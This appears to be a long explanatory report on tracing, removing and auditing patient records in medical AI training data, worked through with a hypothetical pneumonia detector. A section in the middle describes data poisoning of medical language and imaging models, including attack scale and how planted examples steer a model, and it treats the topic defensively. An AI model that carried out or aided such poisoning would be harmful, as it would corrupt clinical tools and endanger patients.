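The learning rate sets how large a step the training takes. Suppose a model has two parameters and two checkpoints.

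| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient of training image | Gradient of missed case | Product of gradients | Times learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (2, −1) | (1, 3) | 2×1 + (−1)×3 = −1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 | 0.05 |
| Sum | | | | 4 | −0.05 |

A positive score means that training on the image also lowered the loss on the missed case. The score here is −0.05, so the image did slight harm. Someone who left out the learning rates would get 4 and conclude that it helped. (Some researchers reverse the sign, so an investigator should check which convention a tool uses.)

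Data Shapley, which Tang and colleagues used on chest X-rays, addresses a weakness of leave-one-out. Suppose two near-identical X-rays each raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 70%, and having both adds nothing more. Removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both a value of zero. Data Shapley adds the images in every possible order and averages how much each one raises accuracy when it is added. Whichever comes first gets 20 points and the other gets none, so each averages 10. Large datasets have far too many orders to try, and even sampling them requires training many models. Tang and colleagues could do this for 2,000 images because they trained only a simple classifier on features from a fixed network.

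### How reliable the scores are

Results in medical imaging are mixed. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs in CheXpert to negative, to test whether influence functions could find them. In the same test on handwritten digits, a cut-off score caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the right ones. On the X-rays, the scores of right and wrong labels overlapped much more. For one misread X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. They considered this better than chance, but even if a fifth of all the images had wrong labels, a random ten would include three or more about a third of the time. They computed H for only the last layer of the 11-million-parameter network, which may explain part of the weakness.

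Data Shapley did better for Tang and colleagues. Among the 100 images with the lowest values, 65 had wrong labels, compared with 20 among 100 random images. A radiologist rereading 100 images would therefore find about three times as many mistakes by starting with the lowest values. But 22 of the 100 most valuable images also had wrong labels. All 22 were labeled "pneumonia" and showed some other abnormality instead, which apparently still helped a classifier with few positive examples. Removing images by their leave-one-out scores made little difference, as the arithmetic for one patient would suggest.

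The most direct way to check the scores is to remove examples, retrain the model and compare the measured effects with the scores. Li and colleagues did this for 50 randomly chosen training examples of a small language model, using 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs. The scores from two methods had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40 with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match. This is better than guessing but too weak to show that a single record caused a fault. The scores were more useful for groups of examples. In a test on only ten passages, removing the 128 highest-scoring examples out of 232,585 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 0.9, while removing the 128 lowest-scoring ones lowered it by less than 0.1.

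Influence scores also vary between training runs on the same data. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping the order of two examples. An example that scored high when it came early scored much lower when it came later. The paper therefore defines influence by how easily someone could tell from the results that an example was missing. In its simplest form, the score is the shift caused by removal divided by the spread between runs. With AUC as the measure, the 4,800 mislabelled images score 0.015 / 0.004 = 3.75 and the single patient scores 0.025. Someone guessing from one model's AUC whether its training included the batch would be right about 97% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the single patient.

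An average can also hide how much an example's effect varies between training runs. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with one whose removal raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs. The averages are equal, but a developer who retrains once will probably see a benefit only from removing the first. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that a score should predict the distribution of outcomes over repeated training, since some examples change that distribution without changing its average.

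Part of the apparent unreliability comes from the tests. Researchers usually check scores by retraining on many random subsets of the data, and each run's random seed adds noise. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset on a standard set of small photographs, but only 0.19 and 0.39 times as much on two language tasks. By their formula, perfect scores on the photographs would have a correlation of about 0.48 with single runs and 0.77 with averages of five. Published figures may therefore understate the accuracy of some methods. Their correction reproduces the usual five-run result with two to five times fewer retrainings.

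Noisy training data, which an investigator is likely to have, make it harder to find the records behind a fault. In linear-regression tests from *Integrated Influence* (2025), influence functions and TracIn fell further behind the paper's own method as the noise grew.

Scores would be most useful early in the investigation of Hospital C's fault. The developer could use them to rank the training images by their effect on the 30 missed cases, send the top few hundred to the radiologists and check the audit trail to see where those images came from. The developer would still have to retrain the model to establish the cause.

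### What FG-Trac tells a patient

Chen and colleagues show a sample FG-Trac report for one participant in an attention deficit disorder study. It lists a positive influence on 22 peers, a negative influence on 36 and a net influence score of 7,486.968.

The figure of 36 means only that 36 sums of gradient products were negative, but a patient could easily conclude from it that her brain scan had harmed 36 people's diagnoses. The 22 and 36 add up to 58, about a tenth of the study's 582 subjects. Chen and colleagues divided the subjects into ten parts for testing, so the "peers" are probably the people in one part.

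The net score of 7,486.968 has no fixed scale. It averages about 129 per peer, whereas in the system's test on photographs, one picture of a deer scored about 9 to 12 on other deer and about −1.6 on unrelated animals. None of these scores can be converted into a change in anyone's predicted risk. FG-Trac's formula also leaves out the learning rate, which was 0.0005 in the study. If that rate stayed constant, including it would reduce the net score to about 3.7. The ranking of participants would be the same, but a patient would interpret the two numbers very differently.

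The score also has no error bar, although it comes from one seed, three checkpoints and the last layer of the network. It is reported to three decimal places, but nobody has tested whether it is that precise.

Chen and colleagues call it clinically consistent that the people the participant influenced most positively had the same diagnosis, but for a yes-or-no model this follows almost automatically from the formula. The last-layer gradient is the model's error (its predicted probability minus the label) multiplied by the person's features. Two people with the same label have errors with the same sign, so the product of their gradients is positive whenever their features are broadly similar. The pattern would appear even if the model had learned nothing useful about the disorder. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues say they avoid interpreting the sign of the scores in relation to diagnosis, which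 is sounder.

The Merkle proof attached to each score doesn't make the score more accurate. A hospital that used FG-Trac to answer patients should report the record's role and the last epoch that used it, but not the scores.

### Records that someone has corrupted

A handful of records can matter when someone has planted them to change one particular behaviour, an attack called data poisoning. The arithmetic for one patient applies only to ordinary records and overall accuracy. Alber and colleagues tested data poisoning on language models in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, which AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, medical misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data raised harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't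 change.

Imaging models are vulnerable too. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* collects laboratory studies in which 100 to 500 corrupted images changed the behaviour of networks trained on 10,000 to 1 million images. That many corrupted images would make up 0.08% to 0.4% of the invented detector's training set. Many of the experiments used everyday photographs, and laboratory results don't show how often anyone attempts this against a hospital.

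A developer who compares the overall AUC of models trained with and without the corrupted images could see no difference and wrongly rule out the images as the cause. The comparison has to measure the behaviour that changed, such as missed pneumonias in one kind of patient. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that hospital staff may also mistake the effects of corrupted training for an attack on the running system.

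An audit trail helps most if someone altered the records after the hospital exported them. If 200 images were altered, comparing the hospital's hashes with the developer's would identify exactly those images, even before anyone knew what was wrong with the model. If the corruption happened earlier, inside the hospital, the hashes would match and the trail would preserve the false record. It could still show that the suspect labels came from one account or one week, and the developer could then retrain without them.

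Web text can't be checked against an original hospital record, and experts can't read billions of words of it. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a database of medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Influence scores may also work better for planted examples than for ordinary records, because planted examples tend to push the model in one direction. Panda and colleagues report that f-INE reliably found planted examples that steered the opinions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

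An attacker who spread a few hundred changes over many accounts and months would leave no obvious group to remove. The developer's best option might then be to return to the last version whose manifest predates the first suspicious entry, and add newer X-rays only after radiologists have reread them.

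## Removing a patient's records after training

Removing planted or mislabelled X-rays improves a model, but removing one patient's correctly labelled X-rays does not. A developer removes those because the patient has withdrawn or the hospital never had the right to share them. Deleting the files is fairly easy with a complete manifest. Removing their influence from the deployed model is harder, because its parameters still reflect what it learned from them. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that no one has yet tested in court whether the European right to erasure extends to a model's parameters.

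### From the request to the confirmation

Suppose the woman with the cough withdraws her X-rays a year after the hypothetical pneumonia detector went on sale. Porter and colleagues propose an eight-step procedure for such cases. For the detector, most of that procedure consists of five tasks.

1. **Locate the examples and their copies.** The hospital looks up every patient number the woman has had, including retired ones, and sends the matching pseudonyms to the developer. The developer finds her two rows in the manifest, then looks for every copy of the images: de-identified files, shrunken versions, backups, and anything it sent to contractors. Copies packed into one large array are easy to miss.
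2. **Block future use.** The developer adds her pseudonym to an exclusion list that the training program checks before it loads any data. It should do this on the first day, since a nightly update could otherwise train on her images while staff are still looking for copies. The list also has to outlast the images, or restoring an old backup would bring them back. To keep her out, the developer has to keep one code about her.
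3. **List the affected models.** The manifests show which released versions trained on her images and which later versions started from those. Saved checkpoints and copies adapted to one hospital belong on the list too. The developer then decides whether hospitals can keep using the detector in the meantime. For one patient's withdrawal they usually can, but a regulator may disagree if a hospital had no right to share any of its 40,000 images.
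4. **Choose a remedy for the deployed model.** The developer sets the test margins before the work starts, so that nobody picks the pass mark after seeing the results.
5. **Record and confirm.** The file should give the versions affected, the remedy, the test results, who approved it and the hash of the new manifest. The letter to the woman should name any version that still carries her influence and give the date when it will go out of use.

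### Five remedies

If a full training run takes six hours, the choices for the detector look like this.

| Remedy | Cost | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model, and exclude her from the next version | Almost nothing | Nothing about the current version |
| Retrain in full | Six hours of computing, plus testing and release | The new parameters owe nothing to her images |
| Retrain one shard | About 18 minutes, plus testing and release | The same, if the developer planned for it before training |
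| Approximate unlearning | Probably minutes, plus testing and release | Nothing provable for a deep network |
| Withdraw the model | Hospitals lose the detector | The model stops affecting patients once every copy and descendant is gone |

Leaving the model alone is the weakest remedy, but it is honest if the developer tells the woman what it means. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, a review of software that rates faces, argues that consent forms should promise at least this much and disclose the rest as a residual risk. To keep that promise, the developer has to train the next version from scratch or from a model that was never trained on her records, not from version 1's parameters.

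Full retraining needs the same care with the starting model. Porter and colleagues warn that it can take days or weeks of computing for large models. Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, call it impractical in healthcare and note that a company like Google could receive millions of deletion requests a month. But for a hospital supplier with a modest X-ray model, six hours of computing adds little to the weeks of testing that follow, and every remedy that changes the parameters needs that testing. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend full retraining as the default for small models.

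### Training in shards

Sharding the data before training reduces the computation needed for exact removal later. *To forget is to preserve* (Singh, Singh and Arora, 2026) describes the usual design, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the training data into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each. To read a new X-ray, it runs all the models and combines their answers. When a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model for that patient's shard. To save more time, it can add each shard's data in slices, keep a checkpoint after each slice, and restart from the last checkpoint before the patient's slice.

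Suppose the detector's developer had put its 60,000 patients into 20 shards of 3,000. One withdrawal means retraining one model. Thirty random withdrawals handled together fall in many different shards. The chance that a given shard escapes all 30 is (19/20)^30, or about 21%, so the expected number of shards touched is

20 × (1 − 0.95^30) ≈ 15.7

The developer would retrain about 16 of its 20 models, which takes 4.7 hours instead of 6. Five withdrawals would affect about 4.5 shards, and 60 would affect about 19.

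Sharding is therefore mainly useful to a developer that has to act on each request immediately. With sharding, handling 30 requests one at a time would take nine hours of computing, compared with 180 hours for 30 full training runs. For a developer that saves up requests for a release every six months, sharding would save little more than an hour.

The developer has to assign whole patients to shards, not single images. If images were assigned at random, the woman's front and side views would land in different shards 95% of the time, and removing 30 patients with two images each would affect about 19 shards. Worse, a developer that looked up only her front view would retrain one model, leave in place another that had learned from her side view, and tell her in good faith that it had removed her. The same thing can happen even with a split by patient if the hospital has given her two patient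 numbers, so the hospital should resolve duplicates before the split.

Each shard model also trains on less data. If 6,000 of the detector's X-rays show pneumonia, each of the 20 models trains on about 300 of them, and a finding that occurs in only 40 patients leaves about two patients per shard. Averaging the 20 models' predictions makes them more stable, which partly makes up for the smaller training sets. Singh and colleagues list further drawbacks, including that the combined model needs more memory and time for each image and that adding shards to an existing model is impractical. Sharding also offers no particular advantage when a hospital withdraws all its records, because its patients are spread across all 20 shards.

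### Approximate unlearning in medical models

Approximate methods skip retraining and adjust the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the withdrawn data. *GRIN+* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared ten of these methods with full retraining, using 7,023 brain MRI scans, 2,357 skin images and 780 breast ultrasound images. The study trained an 18-layer network on each collection, marked a random 10% of the training images as withdrawn, and used each method to remove their influence from the model.

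GRIN+ changes the parameters that matter much more to the withdrawn images than to the others. Suppose parameter A has a gradient of 0.8 on the withdrawn images and 0.1 on the rest, while parameter B has 0.9 on both. The ratios are 8 and 1, so GRIN+ changes A and leaves B alone. It changes A in the direction that makes the model worse on the withdrawn images, with extra weight for images from rare classes.

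On the brain scans, GRIN+ was 17 times as fast as retraining and scored 80.2% on test images, against 76.1% for the retrained model. On the ultrasound images, it was seven times as fast but scored 63.0% against 82.9%, which is too low for clinical use. Seven of the ten methods beat the retrained model on the brain scans, one of them by more than 16 points, most likely because the retrained model was not fully trained. If so, it was a poor baseline for judging the other methods.

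Falcao and Cordeiro (2025) got a better result in *Análise de Desaprendizado de Máquina em Modelos de Classificação de Imagens Médicas*. They tested one method, SalUn, on public collections of tissue, organ and blood-cell images, and it came close to full retraining. Huang and Wang also tested SalUn, but on their ultrasound images it scored 68.3%, nearly 15 points below the retrained model. A developer can't assume that a method that worked on one collection will work on the developer's own data.

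In a larger test, Chen, Thakur and colleagues trained a network to detect Covid-19 from blood tests and vital signs, using about 86,000 patient presentations at Oxford University Hospitals. They removed a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records, five times each, and measured the AUC on later Oxford patients. The original model's AUC was 0.880. They also ran a membership inference test on the withdrawn records, in which a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

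| | AUC, 1% removed | AUC, 10% removed | Membership test, 1% removed | Membership test, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.876 | 0.875 | 0.521 | 0.511 |
| Five existing approximate methods | 0.869 to 0.879 | 0.799 to 0.840 | 0.726 to 0.801 | 0.513 to 0.534 |
| The team's own method | 0.877 | 0.862 | 0.746 | 0.512 |

Full retraining did well on both accuracy and the membership test at every removal size. The approximate methods stayed accurate when they removed 1% of the records, but the membership test could still pick out many of the withdrawn patients. Removing 10% hid the patients but damaged the model. The team's explanation is that a small removal leaves the model close to the original. One patient is about 0.001% of this training set, so the approximate methods probably do poorly at hiding a single withdrawal, the most common kind.

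One of the five methods, Certified Removal, comes from a family that offers a mathematical guarantee. Porter and colleagues note that such guarantees exist mostly for simpler models and remain experimental for deep networks. On this network the method scored 0.767 on the membership test after a 1% removal, so the word "certified" in its name does not mean that it protects patients.

### Small groups of patients

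The Oxford training data contained 855 patients with Covid-19, of whom 29 were Black. Removing a random 10% takes out about three of those 29, a real loss from so small a group. To assess fairness, Chen, Thakur and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the detection rate across ethnic groups. On patients from Portsmouth, it was 8.7 percentage points for the original model. After a 10% removal, it rose to 14.8 points with gradient ascent, a common method that trains the model to do worse on the withdrawn records, and to 11.2 points with full retraining, though retraining slightly reduced it on the Oxford patients.

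The team's own method reduced the Portsmouth figure to 5.5 points by adding a fairness objective to the unlearning. A developer could add the same objective to full retraining, so the result supports the objective more than it supports approximate unlearning.

The group figures are rough. Portsmouth's test data had 72 Black patients, and if they tested positive at the overall rate of 10.9%, about eight had Covid-19. One more missed case would then lower the detection rate by about 12 points. Averaging five training runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same patients.

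Real withdrawals also aren't random. Porter and colleagues give the example of an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander community that withdraws approval for the use of its data in a diabetes-risk model. Removing the data could make the model perform worst for that same community. They also warn that a skin-cancer model that unlearns one group's melanomas may do worse for patients with similar skin. If performance drops for a group, the developer should say so and restrict the model's use in that group until it has other data, because people who withdrew their data didn't agree to worse care.

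### Checking that the removal worked

Singh and colleagues adapted several unlearning methods to a network that outlines brain tissue in MRI scans, and removed whole patients rather than single images. They treated poor performance on the withdrawn patients' scans as proof that unlearning had worked. The best method cut performance on those scans by 93% and kept 84% accuracy on the remaining patients' scans. Most of the other methods ruined the model's performance on all patients.

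A model that had never seen a patient would normally outline that patient's brain about as well as anyone else's, so removing the patient's records should not make the model fail on their scans. A model that fails on one person's scans has learned something about that person, and an outsider could use the failure to work out who withdrew. The failure would also be dangerous if the patient came back for another scan.

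Membership tests measure the right thing but need many patients. Huang and Wang's ultrasound test compared about 50 withdrawn images with 50 others. With so few images, random guessing would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%. The test scored 55% on the retrained model, which was trained without the withdrawn images, and between 44% and 56% across all methods, so it couldn't distinguish successful removal from failure. It could not work with only one woman's two X-rays.

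Porter and colleagues confirm that there is no agreed test for unlearning. They suggest checking accuracy, calibration, performance in key subgroups and, where feasible, membership inference after each removal, against limits fixed in advance. If a model can't meet those limits, retiring it may be the only defensible choice.

After full or sharded retraining, the developer can use provenance records to show that a patient's records were removed, without having to infer this from the model's behaviour. The developer can prove that her pseudonym isn't in the new manifest, and show from the run's log that the training program used that manifest and started from a model that hadn't been trained on her records. Provenance can't verify approximate unlearning in this way, because unlearning of that kind always starts from a model that was trained on them.

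### Requests to delete, without confirmation

Two American institutions had to ask outside AI suppliers to delete patient data in 2026. One was Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, which learned on 6 September that people had entered patient information from its radiology service into AI tools without permission, as Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*. The data included medical record numbers, diagnoses and accession numbers (which identify single examinations), but not names or addresses. In its notice of 5 November, Weill Cornell reported that it had suspended the research, requested deletion of all the data and found no evidence of misuse.

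On 25 May, someone working on an approved study at Loma Linda University Health in California mistakenly uploaded a file to an external AI platform. The file may have contained record numbers, birth dates and some orthopaedic details. Loma Linda University Health (2026) reported in its 27 July notice that it had requested deletion.

Neither institution reported that a supplier had confirmed the deletion, or whether any supplier had trained a model on the data. Weill Cornell should be able to identify the exact examinations easily from their accession numbers. But only the suppliers can list their copies and the models trained on them, so a hospital depends on the terms it agreed before the upload, and it may have agreed none if the upload was accidental.

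### UK Biobank and the National Institutes of Health

UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million British volunteers, controls its data much more tightly. Researchers work on its online platform, where the operator has enforced withdrawals since 1 April 2026. *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* explains that researchers get at least two weeks' notice. On the day a withdrawal is enforced, they lose access to the shared files that contain the withdrawn participant until they accept an updated set. This blocks future use without relying on each research team to remember to exclude the participant.

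Some copies of the data remain with researchers who downloaded it under older rules. UK Biobank says they must delete these copies when their projects end, the last in early 2027. In a report on an April 2026 incident, UK Biobank (2026) apologised for being too slow to police how researchers used participants' data.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers keep models they trained on its data, and share them if nobody could use them to recover participants' records. Researchers must return the parameters to UK Biobank, which can pass them to others. The terms do not require researchers to retrain a model after a participant withdraws, so a volunteer's data can be removed from the platform while models trained on it are still used and shared.

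The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, takes nearly the opposite view of parameters. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model's parameters as a derivative of its training data if that data is genetic and researchers need approval to use it. Researchers can't share such a model with anyone who lacks approval for the data, and can't keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project.

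A rule like this removes everyone's influence at once, on a known date, without tracing individuals. It also discards useful models and does nothing for a participant who wants to leave before the project closes. NIH described the limits as a temporary pause and asked for public comment. In December 2025, it proposed a broader policy for controlled-access data (NIH, 2025), so a team closing a project now should check which terms apply.

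### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to a 2019 settlement that required Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo-app company Everalbum ninety days to destroy its affected models. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other enforcers and litigants have since taken up the idea.

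Because "in whole or in part" sets no minimum, an order like that would require deleting every version of the detector trained on even one unlawfully obtained batch, and every version derived from those. A developer with manifests could show which models were unaffected and keep them, but a developer without manifests might have to delete them all.

FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years, but the commission can reopen them, and it has become less enthusiastic about them. It has set aside its 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes this as a shift in the FTC's approach to AI. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "more extreme measures" but said all options were on the table (Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*).

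That same day the commission announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai then deleted 3 million photos, which it had held for about 12 years, and the models trained on them (Reuters, *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, 2026). It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*). None of these cases involved a hospital, and the FTC has little power over non-profit hospitals, though it could act against a company that sells them models.

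### Whether removing one record is symbolic

Critics can fairly object that removing one patient's records is only symbolic. Removing the woman's two X-rays would not measurably change the detector's overall accuracy. Worse, because scores vary between training runs, retraining to honour one request will change the results of thousands of other patients. The new version will miss some pneumonias that the old one caught and catch some that the old one missed.

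The new version also has to qualify for approval again. A test on 400 pneumonias can estimate an 85% detection rate to within about 3.5 percentage points either way. For a subgroup with 40 pneumonias, the margin is 11 points, so a serious fall in detection for those patients could go unnoticed. A European maker may need its notified body to approve the change. After August 2028, a retrained detector might also lose its exemption from the AI Act's data rules, which gives makers of older models a reason to resist withdrawals.

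These are strong arguments against retraining a tested detector for every removal request, but weaker arguments against removal itself. Patients' own records can shift a model's later predictions about them even when they affect nobody else, so patients have a medical interest in being left out as well as a moral one. Their choice also deserves respect even if it doesn't change the model's average results, just as a hospital wouldn't keep using a withdrawn volunteer's blood samples because the results would be the same.

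Removing withdrawn patients' records in a scheduled release answers most of the safety objection. The detector's developer could train a new version from scratch every six months, leave out everyone who has withdrawn, add new patients, and run the full set of tests once. The woman would wait three months on average, and the developer would have to do the testing anyway. In the United States, a maker can describe planned updates and the tests they must pass in its original application, in what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. Porter and colleagues think such plans could arguably cover unlearning, but neither the FDA nor the EU has set a standard for showing that a removal worked.

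Developers need to act faster when records were used unlawfully, because waiting six months would let them profit from data they should never have had. If those records make up a large share of the training data, the developer should withdraw the affected versions and return to one trained without them. If a hospital sent 50 X-rays by mistake, however, taking a working pneumonia detector away from three hospitals could harm more patients than the 50 images would, and replacing it with a retrained version within weeks is the better remedy.

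## Auditing a model's training records from outside

When a developer says it has removed a patient's X-rays from its model, the hospital that supplied them usually has to take the developer's word for it, as does any hospital considering buying the model. Suppose a fourth hospital, Hospital D, wants the pneumonia detector. It supplied none of the training X-rays and holds none of the keys, so it can't trace any image to a patient. An inspector from the device authority can demand the data but still has to decide which entries to check and how many.

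### What device makers disclose

The easiest place to start is the public record, though it contains very little about training. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices on 15 October 2026, including separately authorised versions of the same product. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices, and the best-known review of these summaries covers 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 13 summaries (1.9%) linked to a scientific publication, and 25 (3.6%) gave the race or ethnicity of test subjects or intended users.

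Neither figure describes training data. The first counts links, not publications, and the second concerns testing and intended use. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices from the same period, and a search of two research databases found peer-reviewed work on 272 of them (39.4%). A buyer should therefore run a search before concluding that nothing has been published. The abstract reports that 53.3% of devices lacked a "training sample size", but the body describes the samples in the devices' evaluation studies, with a median of 300, so this figure too is probably about testing.

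Disclosure about testing has improved. For *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to read the summaries of more than 1,200 devices. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share with prospective tests, which follow patients forward in time, stayed at about 10%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024 gave race or ethnicity.

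*A trustworthy AI reality-check* looked for public information on how 14 healthcare AI products were trained. It found the location of the training data for five, the collection period for three and the labelling procedure for three. Annalise, a product of the company that received I-MED's scans without the patients' knowledge, had the second-highest transparency score, 56.4%, so a relatively high score doesn't mean that patients knew their data was shared.

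### What to ask the seller for

Inspectors and buyers have much the same questions about a model's training records, but an inspector can read the design file behind a public summary, while a buyer sees only what the seller agrees to show.

| Ask for | A sound answer | A reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest behind the version on sale | A row per image, and a manifest hash that the developer lodged with an outsider before training | A description of the dataset, or a list made after the request |
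| Any model that training started from | Its name, version and file hash, and "unknown" where the supplier won't name its data | "We used only our own data", although the technical file names a public model |
| What happened between export and training | Counts that add up, with a reason for each removed image | No removals at all |
| Permission | The approval for each hospital, its dates, and the date of the last opt-out check | One general statement of compliance |
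| The division into training and test sets | Two lists of pseudonyms with none in common | "Divided at random", without saying whether by image or by patient |
| An earlier outside check | Who did it, how many entries they drew, what counted as an error and how many they found | A certificate without numbers |

Hospital D needs the manifest's hash, an auditor's report, and a contractual right to send its own auditor. It doesn't need the manifest, because it could learn nothing from a list of 60,000 pseudonyms without the keys, and it would then have to protect the list.

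A developer that kept no manifest may rebuild one when a buyer asks. That can be honest work, but the developer should label it as a reconstruction, because it shows what the files look like now and not what the program read. Some signs give an unlabelled reconstruction away:

- **The entries are all the same age.** If FHIR entries show that 120,000 images passed through de-identification over four months, but that the system recorded them all in one weekend a year later, someone wrote the entries afterwards.
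- **The entries contain later knowledge.** If a radiologist corrected the woman's report three weeks after the export, a genuine first manifest still gives her label as "no pneumonia". A manifest rebuilt from the hospital's current system gives "pneumonia". A patient number that a later merger created, or a software version newer than the training run, is the same kind of mistake.
- **Nothing ever went wrong.** Real projects have crashed runs, unreadable files and duplicate patients.

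Each of these can have an innocent cause, such as a move to a new logging system, so the auditor should ask before drawing conclusions.

### Purchasing guidance and contract terms

Current purchasing guidance deals mostly with the buyer's own data. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on using AI. It recommends data agreements that define permitted uses, minimize exports, forbid re-identification and preserve the hospital's right to audit. Those terms would keep Hospital D's patient records from being used for training without notice, but they don't cover the records of the 60,000 patients already used to train the detector.

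Europe has template contract clauses for buying AI that go further. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The version for high-risk systems makes the supplier responsible for how it governed the training data, limits what it may do with the buyer's data, and provides for audits. The clauses are optional, and a vendor with many customers may refuse them. Some legal scholars would rather put the duty in device law. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a review published in 2026, includes proposals that manufacturers tell users which types of data trained and validated a device, and that patients be told when a manufacturer might use their data.

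For the detector, a contract that made the training records usable would need at least these terms:

- The developer keeps the manifests until the last hospital stops using the last version descended from them, and deposits a sealed copy elsewhere in case it closes.
- An independent auditor may draw a random sample once a year and whenever a serious fault appears.
- The developer gives notice before it changes the training data or the starting model.
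- The developer tells the buyer when a withdrawal or an unlawful export affects an installed version.
- The developer needs separate written permission to train on the buyer's patients.

Buyers could also ask for a standard form. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, propose one that records data origin, model versions, individual decisions and measures of bias. They tested it on data for 1,000 synthetic patients with a built-in gender bias, and the audit found a significant bias in one of the two models trained on those data. The test shows that the form can hold useful information, but nobody has a reason to falsify it in a simulation.

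Audit rights do little good if nobody uses them. A survey quoted in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* found that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias. Small hospitals that buy the same product would do better to share the cost of one auditor.

### From the trail to the hospital record

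The auditor starts by drawing a random sample from the manifest and tracing each entry back to its source. The auditor has to choose the sample, and only after receiving the manifest's hash from the developer, because a developer that knows which entries will be checked can alter them first. Sampling patients is better than sampling images, since a missing permission affects all of a patient's images.

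The three hospitals hold the keys, so they do the looking up. The auditor watches, because a hospital may not want to find its own mistakes. For each pseudonym they answer three questions:

1. **Does the patient exist?** The key should lead to one real person who had a chest X-ray on the date in the archive.
2. **Was the use permitted?** The approval has to cover that examination and that purpose, and the patient must not have opted out before the export.
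3. **Does the content match?** The hospital compares its hash of the de-identified copy with the developer's, and the label with the report as it stood on the day of extraction.

If a share p of the entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries are all correct is (1 − p)^n. With 5% wrong and 59 entries, that is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An auditor who finds no errors in 59 entries can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 entries, because 0.99^299 is also just under 5%. Even if all 299 are correct, almost 600 of the detector's 60,000 patients could still be recorded wrongly.

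Finding an error doesn't end the audit, but it makes the sample larger.

| Errors found | Patients needed to show under 5% wrong | Patients needed to show under 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The auditor should choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed before drawing any entries. Suppose 5% of the entries are wrong, and the auditor passes the trail if a sample of 59 has no errors. If it has one error, the auditor extends the sample to 93 and passes the trail if no more turn up. The trail then has a 7.5% chance of passing, rather than the 5% it would have if the auditor had committed to one sample size. The kind of error matters too. A label that differs from the report may be a conversion fault, but a patient who doesn't exist is a reason to stop counting and investigate.

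Errors also cluster by hospital. A sample of 59 entries spread over three hospitals gives about 20 from each, and 20 clean entries show only that under 14% are wrong at that hospital. To show that under 5% are wrong at each hospital, the auditor needs 59 clean entries from each, or 177 in all, which takes 59 hours at 20 minutes an entry.

### From the hospital record to the trail

To check that the manifest leaves out everyone it should, the auditor starts at the hospital with the people who opted out, withdrew or belong to the test set, and looks for them in the manifest. A sample drawn from the manifest can't show that they are all absent.

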